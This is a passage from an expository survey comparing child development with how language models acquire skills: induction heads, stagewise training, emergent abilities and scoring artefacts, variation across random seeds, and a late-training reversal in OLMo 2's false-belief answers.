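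*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models acquired most of their *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones better. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The change produced a visible bump in the training loss.

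According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, the change came at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the advantage of later tokens rose from under 0.15 nats (units of loss) to about 0.4. An advantage of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability late in the text as early in it. Whether this change is abrupt depends on how long training lasts. A change that takes 2.5 billion tokens would occupy a quarter of a 10-billion-token run but only 0.25% of a trillion-token run.

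There is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models' in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too, and disabling the heads in small trained models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads form and in-context learning improves at around the same time, which Olsson and colleagues acknowledge could have another explanation.

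Smaller experiments show more of what happens before the change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer trained on a task with five labels. Two of them appeared earlier in each input, and the model had to choose the correct one. It first learned to pick between those two at random. Then the loss fell suddenly, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads formed at the same point in training. First-layer heads had contributed directly to the answers earlier, but cutting off this contribution at the end of training lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The model had replaced one method with another, which makes its earlier plateau a stage in the descriptive sense.

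*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a minimal transformer to 19 quantities. Three grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner, so the step did not depend on slow development elsewhere in the network. The three quantities may slow one another's growth at first, like the two layers in Saxe and colleagues' network, because a record of the previous token is of little use until the induction head reads it.

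### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of one language model into five stages. The model had about 3 million weights and two attention-only layers. It first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then common longer phrases. Next it formed heads that record the previous token, and then induction heads.

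Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same model in *Embryology of a Language Model* and reported the training steps at which most of the stages ended.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned | Share of the run | Share on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | Common pairs of tokens | 2% | 63% |
| 2 and 3 | 900 to 9,000 | Common phrases, then previous-token heads | 16% | 21% |
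| 4 | 9,000 to 17,500 | Induction heads | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 17,500 to 49,900 | Training after the induction heads had formed | 65% | 10% |

The last column, which treats the run as starting at step 1, matters because Hoogland and colleagues located the stages on a logarithmic axis. On that axis the fourth stage looks brief and the first very long, but in training steps the fourth is more than nine times as long as the first. The stages mark real changes in what the model does, but a transition that occupies up to a sixth of training is not abrupt when measured in steps.

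As in the animal and plant network, an important part of the change came before the visible improvement. In-context learning improved clearly in stage 4, but the previous-token heads it needed, which are half of the mechanism, had already formed by then. Tracking only the in-context learning score would have missed them.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain another reported step. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model of similar size to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report a sudden change from fragments to real words that did not appear in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Several statistics they tracked changed together, but most also depend on which words the model wrote, so they don't independently confirm the change.

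### Singular learning theory

Hoogland and colleagues chose the stage boundaries using *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights work equally well, rather than by looking at test scores. One can picture the settings of the weights as positions in a landscape whose height is the loss. Training moves downhill. At the bottom of a valley, some directions lead back up, but others are flat because changing the weights in those directions doesn't change the loss.

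The *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, measures how flat the bottom is. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest point. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small $\varepsilon$

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx k\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $k$ is a constant. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable settings run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda=\tfrac14$. A low coefficient means that the solution tolerates many changes to the weights, while a high one means that it depends on more precise settings. One can think of it as a measure of how complex the solution is.

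The theory predicts steps in an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights and favours those that fit the data so far. After $n$ examples, such a learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of approximately

$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss in that region. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 20 higher. After 10,000 examples, the complex solution gains 100 from its better fit and loses 184 from its complexity, so the learner strongly prefers the simple one. The two balance at about 19,800 examples. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the learner's confidence in the complex solution goes from 10% to 90% over only about 490 examples. The data arrive steadily throughout, and both solutions were available from the start.

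Ordinary training instead follows a single setting of the weights downhill, and Hoogland and colleagues write that the connection between the two processes "remains to be understood". The coefficient is also defined only at the bottom of a valley, but they estimated it at checkpoints from the middle of training. Their strongest evidence is therefore empirical. They placed stage boundaries where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing, and most of the resulting stages coincided with separately measured changes in the model's heads or predictions. Runs with other random seeds gave similar stages.

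Two papers from 2025 extend this work. Wang and colleagues mapped how each of the model's 16 attention heads affected the prediction of different kinds of token. On the map, tokens that continue a repeated phrase moved away from the others as the induction heads formed, which agrees with the stages already identified. The map also showed a structure for predicting spaces and line breaks that nobody had noticed in this model, so a list of stages can leave out important developments because researchers did not know to look for them. They call their approach "embryology" and the map's shape a body plan, comparing their method to how biologists study an embryo, but they do not propose that the model follows a biological schedule.

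Lee and colleagues connect the theory to Saxe and colleagues' network. They predicted that the influence of one example on another could change sign and would peak when the learner moves between solutions. They found both effects in the animal and plant data. They also report that in language models, influence changes suddenly for tokens such as brackets and repeated phrases, at about the same time as known transitions.

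Researchers found the detailed stages in a model with 3 million weights, and a Llama model with 70 billion has more than 20,000 times as many. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models. One plausible reason is that a large model learns many things at once, and thousands of small steps at different times would add up to a smooth curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, still uses the induction head as its case study of a sudden transition. It remains uncertain how much of a large model's development consists of steps that researchers could identify this way.

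### Telling learning from maturation

These networks have no biological schedule, yet they improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that something in a learner matured, whether the learner is a child or a model. A child who suddenly begins to pass false-belief tasks may have matured in some relevant way, or may have been learning the necessary distinctions gradually for years.

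We also can't conclude that children's steps have the same cause as the network's. The formula for $a(t)$ has the same form as the curve Wellman and colleagues fitted to children's false-belief answers, with odds that multiply by a constant factor in each unit of time. But they chose that form for their analysis, as statisticians often do with right and wrong answers, and a maturing brain could produce a similar curve.

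Saxe and colleagues also assume that the learner begins with almost no knowledge and warn that learning can look very different otherwise. Infants probably start with some core knowledge. The *Review* describes evidence that prior knowledge also helps language models, which incorporate new facts more efficiently when the facts relate to something they already know. Saxe and colleagues list theory of mind among the abilities their network can't capture, so their result is only indirectly relevant to the milestone that people most often compare with AI.

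Changing the amount of experience would distinguish a step caused by learning from one caused by maturation. In the network, $t$ counts passes through the data. If a learner meets the same examples half as often, both the wait and the climb from 10% to 90% take twice as many days. A purely maturational step would come at the same age regardless. Gesell and Thompson's twins fit the maturational prediction for stair climbing, since six weeks of extra practice put the trained twin only about a week ahead. The potters' children, who understood much earlier than others that reshaping clay doesn't change the amount, fit the learning prediction better.

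Many abilities probably depend on both maturation and experience. In the equation, maturation could be represented by a $\tau$ that falls as the child grows, so that each experience has more effect at 4 than at 2. The child would still need the experience, and the step would come earlier for children who had more of it. In a model, the learning rate plays the role of maturation, because $\tau$ is inversely proportional to it. A developer can therefore make a step come earlier by raising the learning rate halfway through training. Researchers who find a step at a particular checkpoint should check the learning-rate schedule before they attribute the step's timing to the ability itself.

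## Hundreds of training runs that differ only by chance

A network can learn in steps during a single training run, but the best-known claims about sudden abilities in AI are about model size. People compare finished models, usually one run at each size, and find that a large model passes a test that the smaller ones fail. The extra size may be the cause, but the scoring rule may also have hidden progress in the smaller models, or the large model may have had a luckier run. Researchers can check for luck by training the same model hundreds of times and changing only the random seed, and they have now done this with small networks.

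### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. The paper collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The threshold depended on the model family as well as the skill, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower it.

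They also describe a failure that GPT-3's developers misread. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and the developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and none of the major design changes they had proposed, later did better than guessing.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a typical jump in scores. A model with 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right 1% of the time, a model with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time, and a model with 175 billion got it right 80% of the time. They object to calling this emergence, which is a separate issue from whether the scores really jump. In physics, emergence means that a system has a new and simpler description, as when engineers describe a fluid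 by its pressure instead of tracking its molecules. This doesn't have to happen abruptly.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of the jumps to the scoring. *Exact-match* scoring is all-or-nothing for the tokens of an answer, so an answer of $L$ tokens gets credit with probability $p^L$ if each is right independently with probability $p$. The average number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For answers of ten tokens:

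| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement in token accuracy comes between the first two rows, while exact matches improve mostly between the last two. A small test can hide the early progress completely. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.001 has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

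The addition scores also look different if we convert them to the share of digits that are right. Suppose that each answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently. Exact scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then mean that about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits were right. Growth in the exact score speeds up from about 21 to 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, while growth in the digit score slows from about 64 to 44.

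Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model in which accuracy on each token improves smoothly with the number of weights, $N$. With positive constants $b$ and $c$, it can be written as

$$p(N)=e^{-(c/N)^b},\qquad p(N)^L=e^{-L(c/N)^b}$$

Multiplying by $L$ has the same effect as dividing $N$ by $L^{1/b}$. If $b=0.5$, a model needs 100 times as many weights to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. On a logarithmic size axis, longer answers shift the curve to the right without changing its shape. Under this formula, then, exact-match scoring delays the rise in accuracy but doesn't make it steeper. The rise can look like a jump because the flat start of the curve now falls within the range of sizes that people test.

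Evidence from real models mostly supported this. Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks, and when they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, every model did better than chance even on exact matches. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gives a model full credit on a multiple-choice question if it assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

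Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still flat. But they didn't think this fully explained the jumps, partly because some occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

Later work also found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares performance with pretraining loss rather than model size. It reports that performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, and that this was still true under the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that jumps also remain on some arithmetic and translation tasks. Schaeffer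 and colleagues had claimed only that some reported abilities were artefacts, and said explicitly that models might still have emergent ones.

### Two hundred networks learning to add

Much of this evidence came from a single training run at each size, so neither side could tell how much of a jump was luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size on two tasks:

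- In the counting task, the network gets two numbers and has to write out every number from the first to the second. The sequences had up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.
- In the addition task, the numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The networks wrote their answers backwards and got hints marking the position of each digit, which earlier research had found to help.

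The test problems were longer than any in training, so a network could pass only by learning a procedure that also works on longer problems. The researchers used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition, and varied the networks' size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that did well on the long problems and a cluster that did badly. On the counting task, the scaling curve could therefore take almost any shape, depending on the seed. With the same data and settings, the networks with seed 93 improved suddenly at a certain size, while those with seed 205 improved in nearly a straight line.

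The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve, including seed 93's, connects separate random draws rather than following one individual as it grows. Very small differences in the starting weights may be enough to change the outcome. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect a network as much as replacing all of them.

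### A gradual average and a sudden change in the most common result

Suppose that successful runs score 0.90 on some test and failed runs score 0.05, and that a run succeeds with probability $q$. The average score is

$$0.90\,q+0.05\,(1-q)=0.05+0.85\,q$$

Let larger models have a higher chance of success, with everything else the same.

| Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
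| 0.3 | 0.305 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.05 and 0.90 equally |
| 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.90 |

The average rises by 0.17 at each step, but the most common score jumps from 0.05 to 0.90 once the chance of success passes one half. If the chance of success rose linearly from 0 to 1 along the size axis, the average would have a transition width of 0.8 and the most common score a width of 0. No run scores 0.475, so the average describes the set of runs but not any single run.

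Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on the addition task. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size. The average accuracy, the share of runs above 20%, and the average among those runs all changed more gradually.

On the counting task, the average score fell over a range of sizes as networks gained more heads per layer, then rose again. Among runs that scored above 50%, however, wider networks kept doing better. The overall average fell because runs were less likely to succeed. Someone with a single run at each width might have concluded that the wider networks had lost the ability to count.

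### Two clusters under a continuous score

Exact-match scoring could have produced the clusters, since it can separate runs that differ only slightly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each addition problem by the loss on its worst token, and averaged this over all the problems. They chose the worst token because averaging over all the tokens in a long answer would hide its few errors. The runs still formed clusters under this score, which is continuous and can't exaggerate differences in loss. If two runs differ by 1 on the worst-token loss, their losses must differ by at least 1 on some token.

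A stronger test used pretrained language models and ordinary loss. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report using 80 reinitializations for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture, apparently for the larger model.

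| MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy of the 0.5-billion-weight models (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |

Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so models near 0% were failing to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the format, and less of it from knowledge or reasoning. With 10% MMLU data, the two clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that a single cluster would look so divided. The loss on the training data, however, formed one smooth cluster. So the runs were about equally good at the task they were trained on, but differed in whether they had acquired this skill.

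These runs shared nearly all their starting weights, so they only approximate independent pretraining. They still show that two clusters can appear in a model already trained on a language, and that the scoring rule isn't the only cause of the clusters.

Another experiment trained 80 small networks per configuration to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in training fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. In one configuration, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently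 applied the wrong rule.

In this experiment, even the average over seeds could change abruptly as the mix of training data varied. Average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80% when 10% of the training statements had a nested clause like the one about the unicorn. So averaging over seeds doesn't always produce a smooth curve, because the chance of success can itself change suddenly.

### The smallest network that can succeed

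Zhao and colleagues found that the two clusters appeared abruptly as networks got larger. On the addition task, no network of the smallest size could handle the longer sums. Highly successful runs appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two heads per layer. (The exact threshold for layers is uncertain, because an appendix also lists two-layer networks among those with clear clusters.) The first successful runs were already far ahead of the others, and the runs had not improved together before they split.

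To measure this, the researchers calculated how far the scores at each size would have to move for the full set to match the set at the largest size. This distance dropped sharply where successful runs first appeared and changed more gradually afterwards, including at the size where success became the most common result.

This suggests that the network needs a minimum capacity to learn the skill. For example, single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at lengths seen in training, but none could count to longer lengths, however wide the researchers made them. They might need another layer because counting takes more than one step, like the two-step mechanism of an induction head, which a single-layer model can't use.

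The change is abrupt in number of layers, but layers come in whole numbers, so there is no network with two and a half layers that could show a more gradual change. Somebody who does only one run per size would also usually miss this jump. If only 5% of runs succeed just above the minimum size, a single run there will probably fail, and the skill will seem to require a much larger network than it does.

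### How much full pretraining runs vary

Adding and counting networks are very small and train on a single task. The most detailed evidence about ordinary pretraining comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on about 300 billion tokens. Including earlier runs, there were ten seeds for each size. Each seed determined the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

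Training was mostly stable. Models of the same size had similar accuracy and went through similar phases at about the same steps. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size. With so few runs, the true rate of such failures at that size could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The two outliers were unstable in general, whereas the failed addition networks had trained normally but hadn't learned a procedure for longer sums.

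Models with similar scores can behave quite differently. By the end of training, models that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately on individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On several harder tests, every model was close to guessing. Tests that every run fails can't reveal two clusters, so van der Wal and colleagues' results contradict Zhao and colleagues' less than they might seem to. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each, and found that some abilities appeared suddenly, at points in training that depended on the seed.

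In the outlier runs, statistics of the weights departed from the usual pattern long before test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computation.

Results from larger models are mixed:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly across eight seeds on most benchmarks, even when the order of the data was the same.
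- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. Scores on the BLiMP grammar test were less stable. Training on artificial data before ordinary text lowered them by 0.3 points with one seed and raised them by 0.9 with another, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.
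- *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens, that differed only in their starting weights.

Reinforcement learning can also produce clusters. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes runs with the same code, data and settings but different random seeds. Some runs learned to solve several kinds of equation, while others stalled and solved almost only the easiest kind. With a modified method, six of eight runs did not get stuck this way.

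### What is unknown about frontier models

No developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model, so nobody outside the companies can say how much such a model's abilities depend on its seed. Two studies suggest that they vary less than those of smaller models. Zhao and colleagues found that larger networks generally succeeded more reliably. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest never converged again.

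But large models may be more reliable only on skills that are easy for models of their size. With 10% MMLU data, the larger Qwen models all learned the format that had split the smaller models into two clusters, but with less of this data the larger models split too. If frontier models behave similarly, they will be consistent on most skills that smaller models already have and may vary on the hardest ones, which forecasters most want to know about. Fehlauer and colleagues similarly found that runs agreed more reliably when predicting common words than rare ones.

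### Many children and one flagship model

Psychologists usually study many children, so one unusual child can't make their averages jump. But an average can hide how individuals change. Wellman and colleagues found that children pass false-belief tasks half the time at 44 months. This could mean that every child is guessing, or that half the children understand false beliefs and the other half reliably give the wrong answer. Asking each child two questions would help to distinguish these cases, because the average score would be the same but the spread of scores would differ. If every child guesses, about 25% will get both right, 50% will get one right and 25% will get neither. If half of them understand, 50% will get both right and 50% will get neither.

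A developer usually trains one flagship model at a time, so there is no average over many runs to compare it with. If the chance of success in the earlier example is 0.3 for one flagship and 0.7 for the next, there is a 49% chance that the first fails and the second succeeds. The score then jumps from 0.05 to 0.90, although the average over many runs would have risen only from 0.305 to 0.645. There is also a 9% chance that the first succeeds and the second fails, so that the better-resourced model seems to have lost the ability.

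Someone who sees only these two models can't tell whether the second one crossed a threshold or succeeded by chance. Repeating the flagship run would help but is extremely expensive. It is cheaper to train many small models and look for rare successes instead of relying on the typical result. If 5% of runs succeed at a given size, a developer needs about 45 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success.

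## False-belief reasoning across the checkpoints of OLMo 2

A flagship model can do worse than its predecessor because its training run was unlucky. Scores can also fall within a single run as the model trains on more data. A forecaster who assumes that a model keeps every skill will miss these reversals. Children can lose skills too, and the best-known example is a mistake with verbs.

### Children who say "goed" after "went"

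Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but about 180 do not. Many children say "went" correctly for a while and then sometimes say "goed". Psychologists call this error *overregularization*. It is part of a wider pattern they call *U-shaped development*, in which performance is good, gets worse and then recovers. Parents almost never say "goed", so children are not just copying it.

Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5%, and children used the correct forms for an extended period before making their first error.

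Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, explains how a dip can be a sign of progress. On his account, children store irregular forms in memory and also learn a rule, "add -ed". A stored form normally blocks the rule, but a child who fails to retrieve "went" applies the rule and says "goed". A child who hasn't yet learned the rule says "go" instead. The timing of the errors fits this account. Before his errors began, a child named Adam added "-ed" to 8% of the regular verbs that needed it, compared with 73% during the period of errors. Sarah went from 44% to 85%, and Eve from 11% to 66%. The errors then become rarer, falling from 4.2% in preschoolers to 2.5% in first graders and 1% in fourth graders.

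The dip may be deeper than those rates suggest. Maratsos (2000) points out in *More overregularizations after all* that researchers recorded Adam for about 45 minutes a week, perhaps a fiftieth of what he said. Suppose a child uses the past tense of some verb 20 times a week, gets it wrong half the time for four weeks, and then gets it right for 96 weeks. The recordings would include only one or two uses from those first four weeks, and the error rate over all 100 weeks would be 2%. Adam's overall error rate was 3.6%, but for verbs that appeared fewer than ten times in his recordings it was 54%.

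Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, used much denser recordings of one boy, Brian, covering 8–10% of his speech for most of the study. His overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in a group of recordings that began when he was 2 years and 11 months old. Brian is one child and may not be typical. The study also found that his errors were related to how many regular and irregular verbs he used. Marcus had not found this relationship, which fits a single learning system better than a separate rule. On either account, the child makes the mistake by extending a useful pattern too far, and averaging over many verbs and months makes the dip in accuracy look shallower than it was.

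### One story in four versions

Two studies from 2026 allow us to look for similar reversals in a language model's answers to false-belief questions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues released the first in March, and Rivière and colleagues released the second in June. Both studies used the same 192 stories to test OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their checkpoints and training data.

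In one story, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The story varies in two ways that matter here:

- David is out buying snacks when Marta moves the wine (*false belief*), or he watches her move it (*true belief*).
- The last sentence is "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

The right next word is "garage" if David was out and "fridge" if he watched, whichever way the story ends. The researchers counted the word that a model rated more probable as its answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The true-belief versions are essential because a model that always chose "garage" would get every false-belief question right.

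There are 12 scenarios like this one, each in four versions that mention the two places in different orders, which gives 48 questions for each of the four combinations. Because the order varies, a model can't succeed by picking the place it read about last. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and did not find the stories in it.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues took 50 checkpoints, evenly spaced by number of tokens, from models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. Rivière and colleagues tested the three smaller sizes and spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, which gives more detail early in training and less at the end. For example, if 20 checkpoints were spaced logarithmically between 1 billion and 5 trillion tokens, the last two would be about 1.8 trillion tokens apart, more than a third of the run. With 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, the gap would be 100 billion tokens.

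### Accuracy by model size and amount of training

At the last pretraining checkpoint, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found these accuracies:

| Weights | David out, "thinks" | David out, "goes to get" | David watched, "thinks" | David watched, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

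The smallest model usually chose the wine's real location, as most 3-year-olds do. The largest did well when David was out, but it did much worse than the smallest when he had watched and the story ended with "thinks". Across the study's 17 models, from six families, larger models were better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Young children find true beliefs easier than false ones, while adults find them slightly harder, though the difference is far smaller than in the models.

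Larger models did better only when they had enough training. Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models trained on about 300 billion tokens instead of 4 to 5 trillion. Pythia models stayed near chance overall at every size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved late in pretraining. Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in their data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

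A score near chance doesn't always mean that a model is guessing. Averaged over its checkpoints, the largest Pythia model got 34% of false-belief questions and 64% of true-belief questions right. Its overall accuracy was 49%, but it chose the real location about two-thirds of the time on both kinds of question.

The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model passed 80% on the BLiMP grammar test within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the stories. The ratio is uncertain, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report these points as percentages of the training run, and those imply a much larger gap. With further training, the model's grammar score stayed stable, but its story scores fluctuated and its accuracy on false beliefs fell.

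### A reversal late in training

The clearest reversal is in the 13-billion-parameter model. Rivière and colleagues found that late in pretraining, its accuracy dropped on stories in which David had watched and the last sentence used "thinks", while it rose on stories in which he was out and the last sentence used "goes to get".

Both changes mean that the model was choosing "garage" more often, so perhaps it had only come to prefer the wine's first location. One way to check is to compare how often it chose "garage" when David was out with how often it did so when he watched:

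$$d=g_{\text{out}}-g_{\text{watched}}=A_F+A_T-1$$

Here $g$ is the share of "garage" answers, and $A_F$ and $A_T$ are the accuracies on false and true beliefs. A perfect model has $d=1$. If a model's answers don't depend on whether David saw the move, $d=0$, whichever place it names more often.

For OLMo 2, Rivière and colleagues report averages over all the pretraining checkpoints they sampled, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues report results for the last one.

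| Last sentence and checkpoints | "Garage" when David was out | "Garage" when David watched | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get", average over pretraining | 30% | 22% | 0.08 |
| "Goes to get", last checkpoint | 54% | 10% | 0.44 |
| "Thinks", average over pretraining | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| "Thinks", last checkpoint | 94% | 81% | 0.13 |

With "goes to get", the model became much more sensitive to what David had seen. With "thinks", its sensitivity did not improve, and by the end it chose "garage" nearly every time. Its growing preference for "garage" with this wording made its true-belief accuracy fall. The figures are approximate, because the studies scored the words slightly differently and there is little room for a difference when both shares are near 100%.

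Accuracy on one kind of story fell from 50% to 19%, but the average over all four kinds was 56% over pretraining and 64% at the end, which on its own would suggest modest improvement. A child's error rate obscures changes in the same way when it combines common verbs with rare ones.

It is less clear how abruptly the reversal happened over training steps. Rivière and colleagues call the drop sudden, but their checkpoints were logarithmically spaced, which leaves wide gaps late in training. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every published pretraining checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model, its scores varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next. Both studies support the reversal, but measuring how many steps it took would require closely spaced checkpoints from the end of the larger model's run.

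### How "thinks" changes the answer

People tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it is uncertain or false. A speaker who is sure that the wine is in the fridge would more naturally say "David knows the wine is in the fridge" than "David thinks the wine is in the fridge." Linguists call the hint that comes with "thinks" an *anti-presupposition*. A model that learns this pattern from text may respond to "thinks" by choosing a place where the wine isn't. This gives the right answer if David was out when the wine was moved, but the wrong one if he watched.

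Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the model's internal activity directly, a method called *steering*. They used the post-trained version of the 7-billion-weight model. For pairs of stories that differed only in the last sentence, they recorded the activity at the final token and subtracted the "goes to get" version from the "thinks" version. They averaged the differences to get a list of numbers they call a think vector. They then added this vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model read a story. To keep a scenario's own details out of the vector used to test it, they built that vector from the other 11 scenarios.

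Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to "goes to get" stories made the model more accurate when David was out and less accurate when he watched, as if the story had ended with "thinks". Subtracting it from "thinks" stories had the opposite effects. But adding the vector to "thinks" stories about false beliefs lowered accuracy, perhaps because it disrupted a model that was already doing well.

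The experiment is good evidence that the difference between the two endings affects the answers in the predicted direction. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of "thinks" in particular, because the endings also differ in other ways, such as "is in" and "from", and the vector contains everything that distinguishes them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". "Knows" would be especially useful, because it should remove the bias if the explanation is right.

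### The effects of post-training

Post-training improved some of the weak scores but did not remove the problem with "thinks". Rivière and colleagues found that it markedly improved the 13-billion-weight model's accuracy on "goes to get" stories about false beliefs, but hardly changed its accuracy on either kind of "thinks" story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training made the largest OLMo 2 model worse at true beliefs. The gains for smaller models came mainly from training on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

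Across the 17 models, versions trained to follow instructions were less affected by the wording than the original models. Versions trained to reason step by step were more accurate on average but more affected by the wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that this training specializes models for false-belief questions that include the word "thinks" and makes them worse at the other kinds.

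### Tracking the wine before tracking beliefs

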